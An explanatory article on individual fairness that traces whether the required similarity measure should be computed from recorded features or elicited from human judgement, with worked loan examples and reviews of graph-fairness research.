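# Where the similarity measure for individual fairness comes from: recorded features or human judgement

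## What individual fairness requires and why it needs a similarity measure

Individual fairness is a standard for decisions about people, especially decisions that computer programs make or inform, such as who gets a loan, a university place, a job interview or a diagnosis. It requires that people who are similar for a given task receive similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) introduced its mathematical form. The definition assumes a measure of how similar any two people are, and someone has to supply that measure.

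### The definition and a loan example

Dwork and colleagues describe a decision procedure as a rule M that gives each person a probability for every possible outcome. A lender with such a rule might approve one applicant with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3, and then draw lots accordingly. The definition compares two distances. The distance d(x, y) states how far apart two people are for the task, and the distance D states how far apart their treatment is. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

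D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

In words, the difference in how two people are treated may not exceed the distance between them. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Many later versions, including the one in *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025), multiply the distance by a constant, which only rescales it.

The simplest choice for D in the 2012 paper is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this is the difference between two applicants' approval probabilities. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) and *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) both state the rule in that form. Deciding by lottery lets treatment change by degrees. Under a rule that approves or refuses with certainty, two applicants with different answers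 are at treatment distance 1, the maximum, so any two people whose distance under the similarity measure is below 1 would have to get the same answer.

Suppose three people apply for the same loan. Ana and Ben have almost the same ability to repay, and their distance under the measure is 0.1. Chloe's finances are much weaker, and she is at distance 0.6 from Ana and 0.55 from Ben. If the lender approves Ana with probability 0.80, Ben's probability must lie between 0.70 and 0.90, since a distance of 0.1 allows a gap of at most 0.1. If the lender chooses 0.75 for Ben, Chloe's probability can be anything from 0.20 upwards, because 0.80 − 0.60 and 0.75 − 0.55 both equal 0.20.

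The lender does not have to use that latitude. Approving all three with probability 0.80 also satisfies the rule, and Dwork and colleagues point out that treating everyone identically always does. They let the decision-maker choose among the policies that satisfy the rule by minimising its expected losses. The distance between two people also doesn't determine which of them should do better, so Ben may come out ahead of Ana or behind her. The 2012 paper gives the example of two advertisers who use the same measure of creditworthiness, one to find customers with good credit and the other to find customers with poor credit.

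A distance of 0.1 also means little without a scale. The same paper considers another way to measure differences in treatment, which limits the ratio between two probabilities instead of the gap. Under that rule, a distance of 0.1 would keep Ben's probability between roughly 0.78 and 0.82. Anyone who supplies distances therefore has to know how the rule will use them.

Group fairness instead compares averages. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) sets out its simplest version, demographic parity, under which a lender approves the same share of applicants from each group. Checking this doesn't require a similarity measure. But demographic parity guarantees nothing to a particular applicant. A lender who approved the best-qualified tenth of one group and the worst-qualified tenth of another would still satisfy it.

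### What a wrong measure does

Ilvento (2019) stresses in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that the assurance individual fairness gives is only as good as the similarity measure behind it. Distances that are too large allow unequal treatment of similar people. Suppose the lender's measure puts Ana and Ben at distance 0.5 instead of 0.1, perhaps because they live in different districts. The lender can then approve Ana with probability 0.80 and Ben with probability 0.30, and an auditor who applies the same measure will find nothing wrong.

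Now suppose the measure sets the distance between Ana and Chloe at 0.05. The lender has to bring their chances of approval to within 0.05 of each other, either by approving Chloe for a loan that she will struggle to repay or by refusing Ana most of the time. Distances that are too small force the lender to give similar treatment to people who differ in ways that matter for the loan. If every distance is zero, all applicants have the same chance of approval, whatever their finances.

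Ilvento treats overestimating a distance as the more serious error, because only overestimates can lead to a violation of the definition. A rule that respects distances smaller than the true ones also respects the true ones. Ilvento therefore uses a submetric, an approximation that exceeds no true distance by more than a small margin α. A separate condition prevents the approximation from shrinking every distance to zero by requiring at least a fraction β of all pairs to keep at least a fraction c of their true distance. In the loan example, a measure that halved every distance would still be a submetric. Ben would have to come within 0.05 of Ana, which is stricter than necessary but still satisfies the definition.

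This is a correct reading of the formula, which does not require anyone to treat different people differently, but Dwork had a broader view of fairness. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork said that treating similar people similarly is only part of fairness and that some differences call for different treatment. If Ana is denied a loan because a measure does not distinguish her from Chloe, she has a complaint, even though the measure can still satisfy the submetric condition.

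A single measure can also place similar people far apart and dissimilar people close together. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering while the less talented go into finance, and a majority in which the pattern is the reverse. If an organisation looking for talent compared candidates by subject, it would place a gifted minority engineering student far from a gifted majority finance student, who is the closest match, and would place that finance student next to a weak minority finance student. To get these distances right, someone has to know how each culture steers its students. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that the "awareness" in the paper's title refers to this cross-cultural awareness.

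### One measure for each task, in several forms

The measure is task-specific, so the same two people can be close for one decision and far apart for another. Dwork's example in the interview was advertising, where it makes sense to distinguish between people when selling hair products in a way that would be illegal when selling financial products. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. For diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, the measure should capture how similar two X-rays are only in the features relevant to pneumonia.

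A system can be unfair as a whole even if it is fair for each task separately. Dwork and Ilvento consider a website with one advertising slot, for which an employer and a seller of household goods compete. Two visitors may be at distance 0 for the job, because they are equally qualified, but far apart for household goods, because only one of them is shopping. If the seller outbids the employer when the shopper visits, the shopper sees the job advertisement less often than the other visitor does, even though each advertiser bids fairly by its own measure. A similarity measure that suits one decision therefore can't be assumed to suit another decision.

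In the 2012 definition the measure is a distance, usually called a metric. Strictly, a metric must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, under which the distance from Ana to Chloe may not exceed the distance from Ana to Ben plus the distance from Ben to Chloe. Dwork and colleagues use the word but note that they require only that distances are never negative, are the same in both directions, and are 0 from each person to themselves. The weaker requirement matters in practice because several popular ways of scoring similarity fail the triangle inequality.

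Researchers who work with network data usually write the measure as a matrix, a table with one row and one column per individual and a similarity score in each cell. In *GFairHint*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call it the oracle similarity matrix. Higher scores mean greater similarity, so they divide by the score to set the limit: the difference in treatment between two individuals may not exceed ε/S, where S is their similarity and ε is a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a similarity of 0.5 allows a difference of up to 0.1, and a lower similarity allows a larger difference.

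Such a table grows quickly. A thousand loan applicants make 499,500 pairs. The largest dataset that Xu and colleagues used, a citation network, has 90,941 papers in its training set, which make more than four billion pairs. One earlier method could not run on that dataset because it has to hold the whole table in memory. Salganik and colleagues regard complete tables as unrealistic in many applications, because computing every entry takes too much processing and expert judgements cost too much.

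A simpler form is the fairness graph, a network that links individuals who should be treated alike. In the simplest version, each pair is either linked or not, so Ana and Ben would be linked and Chloe would have no links. This discards degrees of similarity, but people have less to specify. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that people find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to state a precise numerical measure of who is similar to whom, but can judge whether two particular individuals deserve similar treatment. Xu and colleagues instead build a graph from a continuous table by linking each individual to the few others with the highest scores.

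The word "oracle" has two meanings in research on individual fairness. In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) imagine an oracle that understands what is truly fair and accepts or rejects a decision rule in its context. In work on networks, "oracle" only means the similarity values that a method treats as correct, whatever their source. *SaGIF* (2025), for instance, computes its oracle similarity matrix from the recorded features of the individuals in a network and the links between them, using cosine similarity, a score based on the angle between two lists of numbers. A high fairness score against such a matrix means that the model's outputs are consistent with the matrix, which may itself be wrong about how similar those individuals are.

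### Where the measure was supposed to come from

Dwork and colleagues wrote that the metric should ideally express ground truth, meaning how similar two people really are for the task. They expected ground truth to be unavailable in most cases, and then the metric may reflect the best approximation on which society can agree. Either way, it should be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Their framework does not rely on trusting the company that makes the decisions, so they did not want that company to write the metric. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose one.

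They also argued that institutions already use such measures without calling them metrics. Their examples include credit scores in lending, combinations of test scores and grades in university admissions, and advertisers' practice of treating buyers of one product in one postcode as equivalent to buyers of another product elsewhere. Their most developed example was AALIM, a project to help heart specialists find earlier patients similar to the current one by comparing heart ultrasound videos, heart sounds, electrocardiograms and doctors' reports. They acknowledged that AALIM did not yet provide the distance their definition needs. A credit score is also an awkward model because, as they remark in a footnote, a single number of that kind looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity.

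These examples show that institutions compare people all the time, but not that the comparisons are fair. The mathematics cannot establish that either, because, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, their method enforces whatever metric it is given, whether or not it is correct. Dwork sounded less hopeful in the 2016 interview, doubting that humans can agree on who is similar to whom and seeing no way to get a good answer from machine learning. Dwork proposed instead to make the metric public, so that people could argue about it and influence how it evolves. George reports in *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern* that Dwork later added that the metric would have to come from a fair system, and that such a system does not always exist.

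The 2012 paper describes both approaches that others have since taken. It suggests that machine learning could build part of the metric from data, particularly for pairs within the same group, and that comparisons across groups may need human insight and domain knowledge. It also describes a panel of experts who state the distance for selected pairs, and raises the problem of how few questions to the panel would be enough to recover every distance to within a fixed factor. Xu and colleagues say that the metric commonly comes from the same two sources, either the recorded features of each individual or annotation by people outside the system. They used features for four of their five test datasets, because those four contained no human judgements of similarity.

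*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) lists the question of where the similarity metric comes from among the main obstacles to using individual fairness. Seven years later, Olson and colleagues still call it the bottleneck. They think it is hardly ever realistic to get expert judgements on everyone in a population, and that the question of how to derive a distance from observed data without further context has no well-defined answer.

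Subjectivity, bias and missing domain knowledge affect both human judgement and recorded features, though not in the same way. Human judgement is usually criticised as subjective, and *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) warns that differing evaluations of similarity can introduce bias and human error. But a computed score also depends on someone's choice of features and formula. Bias can enter through either the annotators or the records, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They add that a sound measure for a real application requires comprehensive domain knowledge, which researchers often work without. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) states that choosing a measure requires deep knowledge of the case, but for simplicity it adopts Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two sets of recorded features.

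## Computing similarity from recorded features

Feature-space similarity is computed from the data recorded about each person. One argument for it is that it is practical. A lender with the records of a thousand applicants can use one formula to score the similarity of every pair, and can compare a new applicant with all the others as soon as the form arrives. The lender does not need to recruit, train or pay annotators. An outside auditor can check the scores, because anyone who runs the same formula on the same records gets the same results. Publishing the measure, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, requires little more than naming the features and the formula.

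Supporters also point to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Annotation by outsiders is open to subjectivity and bias and is often impractical, as Xu and colleagues note. In *On the Sensitivity of Individual Fairness* (2024), He, Kang and colleagues add that every new task needs its own round of judgements, which takes much human effort, and that some judges may be malicious. They are also wary of measures whose weights a model learns alongside its main task, because it is hard to tell whether such a measure promotes fairness or sacrifices it for accuracy. A formula fixed in advance does not have that problem.

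### Two formulas and three applicants

Both of the common formulas treat a person's record as a list of numbers, or vector. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors x and y:

√((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can fall to −1, but only if some entries are negative. Dividing by the lengths removes them from the result, so doubling every number in a record changes nothing.

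Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank the same applicants differently. Three new loan applicants are described by income in thousands and years employed: A (40, 10), B (80, 20) and C (40, 2). B is slightly more similar to A by cosine similarity, at 1.00 against 0.98 for C, but C is much closer to A by Euclidean distance, at 8 against 41 for B. Cosine similarity depends only on the ratio between the two features, which is the same for A and B because B has twice A's income and twice A's years in work. Euclidean distance depends on the size of the differences, and C differs from A only by eight years in work.

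This disagreement changes what the fairness rule requires. If the lender takes 1 minus the cosine as the distance, A and B are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of approval, although B earns twice as much. This distance also breaks the triangle inequality. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer pair is 1 apart. Ignoring the size of an income is hard to defend for a loan, but ignoring length often makes sense when comparing texts. If the features are word counts, a long abstract and a short one that use the same words in the same proportions are probably about the same subject, and only cosine treats them as alike.

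Similarity also depends on the units used. If the lender counts employment in months instead of years, A becomes (40, 120) and C becomes (40, 24), and their cosine similarity drops from 0.98 to 0.76, although neither applicant has changed. Euclidean distance has the same weakness. An applicant with an income of 50 and ten years in work is farther from A than C is when employment is measured in years (10 against 8), but much nearer when it is measured in months (10 against 96).

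The usual remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its average from every value and dividing the result by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Measuring a feature in years or in months then gives identical results. Some analysts divide without subtracting the average. The table shows each treatment for the three applicants.

| Treatment of the features | Cosine, A and B | Cosine, A and C | Distance, A and B | Distance, A and C |
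|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands, employment in years | 1.00 | 0.98 | 41.2 | 8.0 |
| Income in thousands, employment in months | 1.00 | 0.76 | 126.5 | 96.0 |
| Divided by the standard deviation only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Fully standardized | −0.82 | 0.62 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Full standardization turns A and B from a perfect match into near opposites. Subtracting the averages makes the average applicant the zero point, so cosine compares the directions in which applicants differ from that average. A earns less than the average of the three, and B earns more. The procedures behind all four rows are defensible, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of them for lending.

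Standardization also makes each score depend on who else is in the data, so the computation is repeatable only as long as the pool of applicants stays the same. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, has an income of one million and has worked for 20 years. D raises the average income so much that A, B and C all fall below it, and the standardized cosine of A and B moves from −0.82 to −0.07.

Standardization also does not determine which features should be included or how much each should count. It gives every feature the same spread, which in effect treats them as equally important. If a lender records income, savings, rent and employment, the first three tend to rise together, so the measure in effect counts money three times and employment once. Irrelevant features get as much weight as relevant ones, and so does a postcode that stands in for race.

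### From a similarity matrix to a fairness graph

Feature-space similarity became standard in research on networks, where each individual is a node and the links might be friendships, citations or joint publications. Kang, He and colleagues brought individual fairness to this field in *InFoRM* (2020), and the survey *Graph Learning* (2025) credits them with the first comprehensive study of individual fairness on networks. They acknowledged that finding an appropriate similarity measure is hard and may require expert knowledge of legal, ethical or social concerns. Their method takes the measure as given and accepts any table of similarities in which no entry is negative and each pair has the same score in both directions.

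From that table they compute a single bias score for a model's results:

Bias = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ S(i, j) ‖Yᵢ − Yⱼ‖².

Here S(i, j) is the similarity of individuals i and j, and Yᵢ is the model's result for i. The score adds up the squared differences in treatment over all pairs and gives more weight to similar pairs. This is looser than the original definition, which sets a limit for each pair separately, because the total can be low even when the violation for one pair is large.

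Kang and colleagues filled the table using cosine similarity and, separately, the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For two of their three tasks, they discarded every similarity below a cut-off, the mean of the non-zero values plus 0.75 standard deviations, so pairs below it impose no fairness requirement. The cut-off is a statistical convenience, and no one had judged that pairs of people just below it may fairly be treated differently.

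Their results for one task show that the choice of formula can affect accuracy. They adjusted a model's outputs for fairness, then used those outputs to predict missing links in a network of interactions between human proteins. Accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.682 before the adjustment. It rose to 0.713 when they defined similarity with the Jaccard index and fell to 0.634 when they used cosine similarity. Both versions removed at least 90% of the bias, but they measured each version's bias against its own similarity table, so the percentages don't show which version was fairer.

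Dong, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, replaced distances with rankings. Distances between people and distances between outcomes are on different scales, so it is difficult to say how much difference in treatment a given distance should allow. A fixed limit can also give odd results. In their illustration, the pair with the closest outcomes for one individual violates the limit, while a pair that is far apart satisfies it for another. Their method, REDRESS, therefore ranks everyone else by similarity to each individual and compares that order with a ranking by how close their outcomes are to that individual's. If the oracle similarity matrix ranks the others by similarity to u1 as u4, u3, u2, u5, the model is fair to u1 when its outputs produce the same order.

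Ranking removes the problem of scale, but the results still depend on the choice of measure. Cosine similarity on the raw numbers ranks B ahead of C as a match for A, while Euclidean distance does the reverse, so a model that is perfectly fair to A under one measure is unfair under the other. A ranking also gives every person a closest match, even someone who resembles nobody in the data.

GFairHint, the 2023 method of Xu and colleagues, turns a ranking of this kind into a fairness graph:

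1. Each individual gets a feature vector. For papers in the ACM citation network, this is a count of the words in the title and abstract, drawn from a vocabulary of more than 8,000 words.
2. The cosine of every pair of vectors fills the oracle similarity matrix.
3. Each individual gets a link to the K others with the highest scores, with K set to 10 in the main experiments.
4. A separate neural network learns to predict these links. In doing so it produces a short vector for each individual, the "fairness hint", which the main model receives as additional information.

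The third step discards most of the information in the cosine values. A paper with fifty near-duplicates keeps links to only ten of them, plus any others that have it among their own ten closest papers, while a paper on an unusual subject gets ten links to papers that barely resemble it. Xu and colleagues tried values of K from 5 to 20 on their largest dataset, and their method beat the alternatives at each value. This result supports the training method, but changing K also changes who counts as similar.

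### What the cosine experiments measure

Xu and colleagues score fairness mainly by NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places). It compares the ten others most similar to each individual according to the oracle matrix with the ten most similar according to the model's outputs. Matches near the top of the list count for more. In the simplest version, a match in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points (1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth), and the total is divided by the highest possible total. A list with five matches scores 65% if they occupy the first five places and 35% if they occupy the last five.

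On the ArXiv data, a citation network whose papers the model sorts into 40 categories, an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN) scored 75.0% for fairness, measured by agreement with the cosine matrix. The REDRESS ranking method alone raised the score only to 75.3%. Fairness hints raised it to 81.9%, and hints combined with REDRESS raised it to 85.5%. Classification accuracy stayed at about 70% throughout.

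The ordinary model scored 75% even though nobody had trained it to be fair. One likely reason is that its inputs are the same vectors used to compute the cosines. Any error in the features can therefore affect both the model and the similarity measure, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

The team then repeated the experiments with Euclidean distance, using only GraphSAGE models. To convert a distance into a similarity, they divided it by the largest distance between any two individuals and subtracted the result from 1. The table shows the GraphSAGE NDCG@10 scores (in %) for both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

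| Dataset | Cosine, ordinary model | Cosine, with hints | Euclidean, ordinary model | Euclidean, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv citations | 75.5 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| ACM citations | 30.6 | 36.1 | 37.4 | 43.3 |
| Computer science co-authors | 46.3 | 51.0 | 42.9 | 49.8 |
| Physics co-authors | 30.7 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 27.0 |

The results follow much the same pattern under both measures, including the failure of hints alone on the physics network. Xu and colleagues conclude that their findings generalize to other continuous measures based on recorded features. This is a reasonable conclusion about the training method, but the experiments do not show whether the two measures agree about who is similar, because the Euclidean experiments scored each model against the Euclidean ranking and the cosine experiments against the cosine ranking. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the measures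 agree. They state in a footnote that they aim to show that the method works with existing fairness measures, and that they do not develop or evaluate such measures.

A second ranking score in the same experiments, ERR@10, varies more with the similarity formula. On the ArXiv data, the ordinary GraphSAGE model scored about 92% when the ranking came from cosine similarity and 49% when it came from Euclidean distance, with practically the same accuracy. Someone who read only ERR@10 would therefore judge the fairness of an ordinary model very differently depending on the formula.

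The conversion from distance to similarity also makes the similarity of two people depend on the largest distance in the pool. Among A, B and C, the largest distance is 43.9, between B and C, and A and B have a similarity of 0.06. Adding the millionaire D raises the largest distance to about 960 and the similarity of A and B to 0.96. If a difference in treatment may not exceed ε/S, with a tolerance of 0.05, the permitted gap between A and B shrinks from 0.83 to 0.05. NDCG@10 would not reflect this change, because the order of the pairs stays the same.

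The individuals in these networks are papers and researchers, and the "treatment" is a predicted category. Two papers with similar vocabularies probably belong in the same category, so cosine similarity is a sensible measure for this task. The experiments offer little evidence about loans or job interviews, where the relevant similarity is harder to determine from recorded features.

Cosine similarity is nevertheless still used. In December 2025, Salganik and colleagues followed what they called standard practice and used the cosine similarity of node features as a simulated ground truth on six networks. Their method is for cases where experts have judged only some of the pairs, so they imitated those experts by discarding cosine values below a threshold and randomly sampling the rest. The simulated experts therefore never disagree with the cosine formula, though real experts might.

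Other researchers object to the choice of features rather than the formula. Sium, Li and Varshney (2024), in *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information*, criticise earlier work for looking only at each node's features and ignoring the structure of the network. They argue that a model that ignores this structure can be systematically biased against unprivileged individuals. For example, two researchers with similar publications but very different positions in a network would count as similar if only their publications were compared, but not if their positions were also considered.

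### How much the results depend on the measure

He and colleagues acknowledge that, with so many formulas available, it is unclear which one individual fairness should use. They consider almost any measure in use imperfect, because of poor domain knowledge, noise or deliberate manipulation. To test how much a fair model's results change when the similarity table changes slightly, they altered the tables at random, retrained the models and recorded the largest change in any result.

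In these tests, no similarity formula was the safest choice for every task. For PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a network by importance, the results changed less under the Jaccard index than under cosine on all five networks. On the protein network, the largest change was about 0.00000003 with Jaccard and 0.0000001 with cosine. On three other networks, the changes under cosine were as large as several million, evidently because the calculation had broken down. For spectral clustering, which sorts nodes into groups, cosine was more stable on four of the five networks. The researchers explain that PageRank depends only on the links, whereas clustering usually compares vectors.

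Deliberate changes did more damage. The team searched for small changes to the similarity table that would distort the results most, then used NDCG over the first 50 places to measure how well the fair PageRank list still matched the original list. Agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.66 on a network of astrophysicists with Jaccard similarities, and from 0.89 to 0.46 on a network of Twitch users with cosine similarities, though it rose slightly on a network of Facebook pages. A computed measure has no annotators to bribe or mislead, but anyone who can change the records or links can change the similarities. He and colleagues also developed a training method that removed most of this sensitivity, but it stabilises the results around the original table even if that table is wrong.

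Fairness results also depend on the rule used to score a model from the similarities. When Salganik and colleagues tested GFairHint with only part of the similarity information, its total InFoRM bias on a co-authorship network was about 20 times that of an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues had used a ranking score and found GFairHint fairer than an ordinary model on one of their two co-authorship networks, the one for computer science. The missing information may explain the difference, which is the explanation Salganik and colleagues give, but the two scores also measure different things. Doubling all of a model's output numbers quadruples its InFoRM bias but doesn't change the order of the outputs by distance.

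### Similarity of text embeddings

When the record is a text, such as a job application or a doctor's notes, researchers often compare embeddings instead of word counts. An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to a text. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

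In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) computed embeddings for 1,273 medical examination questions from the US version of the MedQA test and paired each question with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. They gave each pair to a language model, Qwen3-14B, and instructed it to make similar decisions for similar cases, based on clinically decisive features and not on sensitive attributes. The model's accuracy was 84%, compared with 68% when it answered one question at a time.

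In the clearest example, two women fall ill after an emergency appendectomy abroad, one aged 43 in Haiti and the other aged 48 in Guatemala. Their laboratory results match, the cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.96, and the correct answer for both is an adverse effect of the anaesthetic. A doctor would also consider these patients alike. But the experiment measured whether the model answered correctly, not whether it treated similar patients fairly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity measure, because the paired version gave the model a second question, more detailed instructions and a review step when its answers conflicted.

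A more basic objection is that cosine similarities can change even when a model's predictions don't. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied matrix factorization, a simple way to learn embeddings for recommender systems. The model gives each user and each item a vector, and it predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Multiplying the first entry of every user vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions the same, but it changes the angles between user vectors and therefore their cosine similarities.

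Suppose two users have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of each by 10 gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Multiplying the second entry instead gives (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98. All three versions fit the data equally well, so we cannot tell from the data whether these users are nearly identical or nearly opposite.

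In practice, training usually includes regularization, a penalty that keeps the numbers small, and some penalties do single out one scaling. The similarity then depends on which penalty the engineers chose, usually for reasons unrelated to similarity. Steck and colleagues conclude that cosine values can be meaningless and warn against using them blindly. Switching to Euclidean distance does not avoid the problem. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) had already shown that changing the regularization also changes the distances between users.

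The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they have not shown this. Their prediction is relevant to the fairness experiments because the ArXiv features that Xu and colleagues compared are learned embeddings. The argument does not apply to the ACM features, which are word counts.

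*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If training keeps every vector at length 1, individual entries can no longer be stretched freely, and the angles are no longer arbitrary. The constraint has to apply during training because rescaling the vectors afterwards doesn't change their angles or cosines. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two measures always rank people in the same order and the conflict over A, B and C cannot arise.

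A well-defined cosine can still measure the wrong kind of similarity for the task. Wang and colleagues include, among their highly similar pairs, two questions about a trial of the same asthma drug. The first is why the standard error is larger in one group of patients, and the second is which statistical method suits a similar study. The questions share a subject, but knowing the answer to one doesn't help answer the other.

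## Asking people who is similar

A doctor who read the two asthma questions would see that they test different knowledge, but might struggle to write a rule that separates such pairs. Supporters of human judgement think fairness is often like this. Jung, Kearns and colleagues argue in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* that people often cannot explain what they mean by fairness but can recognise fair and unfair treatment in particular cases. Their example is the 2018 US Open tennis final, in which the umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange. The player James Blake wrote on Twitter that he had said worse and received only a warning. Blake made his judgement by comparing two cases, without proposing a general rule for umpires.

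A formula misses any part of fairness that has no simple description. Jung and colleagues compare their approach to machine learning, which uses examples to learn distinctions that nobody can write down as rules. They also liken it to moral perception, the philosophical theory that people know what is fair by perceiving it in particular cases rather than by applying rules. The comparison with machine learning is imperfect because a programmer can usually check whether a photograph shows a cat, but there is no such check for a judgement of fairness.

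People can also draw on knowledge that the records lack. Ilvento gives the example of a university applicant who took a year away from school. The record shows only the gap, but an admissions officer knows that a year of illness and a year's suspension mean different things, and can ask which it was. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum describe a recruiter who knows that researchers in programming languages collect fewer citations than equally good researchers in machine learning. A distance computed from raw citation counts would put equally good researchers from the two fields far apart. An engineer could correct the formula, but only after someone had pointed out the difference between the fields.

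Other parts of the judgement are moral, and more data would not settle them. A lender could treat applicants as similar if they are equally likely to repay. But Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, point out that a society may instead want to count only the attributes that people can change, or to make up for past discrimination even if the people it favours perform less well on average. Jung and colleagues would give the choice among these aims to the people whom the decisions affect and to experts who know the setting, not to researchers alone.

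### Which questions to ask

Ilvento assumes that nobody can compare more than a few individuals at a time, so every method has to build the measure from answers to small questions. The table shows four common questions, using the loan applicants Ana, Ben and Chloe as examples.

| Question | Answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are Ana and Ben, from 0 to 1? | A number | Nothing in principle, but people find it hard and use different scales |
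| Is Ana more similar to Ben or to Chloe? (triplet) | A name | The size of either distance |
| Do Ana and Ben deserve similar treatment? (pair) | Yes or no | Degrees of similarity |
| How suitable is Ana for the loan, from 1 to 5? (rating) | A score for one person | The reasons for the score |

The fairness rule needs numerical distances, but few people have practice in giving them. Ilvento expects the task to get harder as the answers accumulate, because each new number has to fit the earlier ones. If a judge puts Ana 0.1 from Ben and Ben 0.2 from a fourth applicant, Dan, the triangle inequality rules out any distance above 0.3 between Ana and Dan. Judges also use the same scale differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares human and computed similarity between words, gives this as the reason researchers turned to triplets.

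Experiments support the preference for comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 100 workers per task. In one task, some workers estimated the distances between pairs of cities, while others said which of two pairs was farther apart. Those who compared were wrong 17% of the time. When the researchers converted the estimates into comparisons, 46% were wrong, which is little better than guessing. The median time was 84 seconds for comparisons and 305 seconds for estimates.

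Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. The advantage was smallest for judging advertising slogans, which had no true answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead (29% with comparisons, 31% without). That task is probably the closest of the seven to judging fairness, so the result for cities may overstate how much comparisons help here.

A comparison also yields less information, because it has only two possible answers. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) finds that either kind of answer can give the better estimate, depending on how noisy the answers are. To choose between them, Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers of each kind on questions with known solutions, and using comparisons if their error rate is low enough. This test isn't available for fairness, because nobody knows the true distance for any pair.

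What a triplet lacks is scale. Halving every distance would not change a single answer, but it would halve the gap in treatment that the rule allows. Olson and colleagues recover a scale from triplets alone by assuming that experts make more mistakes when the two distances are nearly equal. In their model, the probability that an expert finds Ana more similar to Ben than to Chloe is

1 / (1 + exp(d²(Ana, Ben) − d²(Ana, Chloe))).

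The expert picks Ben half the time if the two distances are equal, and 88% of the time if Chloe's squared distance is larger by 2. This approach allows for wrong answers, and experts never have to give a number, but it assumes that the true measure is a Mahalanobis distance, which puts adjustable weights on the recorded features and their combinations. The measure's scale also reflects how reliably experts can tell people apart, which may not match how large a gap in treatment is fair.

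Yes/no questions about pairs are easy to understand, but a "yes" doesn't specify how differently the two people may still be treated. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) therefore asks separately how large a gap in scores is acceptable. Jung and colleagues offer four answers instead of two: treat A and B the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. No distance can express the one-sided answers, because a distance is the same in both directions.

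In this scheme, a judge is free to say that Ana and Ben deserve the same treatment, and that Ben and Dan do, but that Ana and Dan do not. If the lender gives each matched pair exactly the same chance of approval, Ana and Dan also get the same chance, despite the judge's answer. If the lender allows a small gap within each matched pair, Ana's and Dan's chances can differ, but by no more than the two gaps combined.

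Jung and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates a simpler form of the question, using the COMPAS data that ProPublica published in 2016. The data are records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with risk scores from the COMPAS tool. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the two should get the same prediction of reoffending. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and severity of charge, but not whether the defendant went on to reoffend. The students had no stake in the decisions, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS policy from the students' answers.

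Ratings need the fewest answers, one for each applicant instead of one for each pair. But a rating, like a credit score, measures quality rather than similarity, so two applicants may each get three stars for different reasons. Mismatched scales are also a problem again, unless the same people rate everyone or each applicant gets enough ratings to average out the differences.

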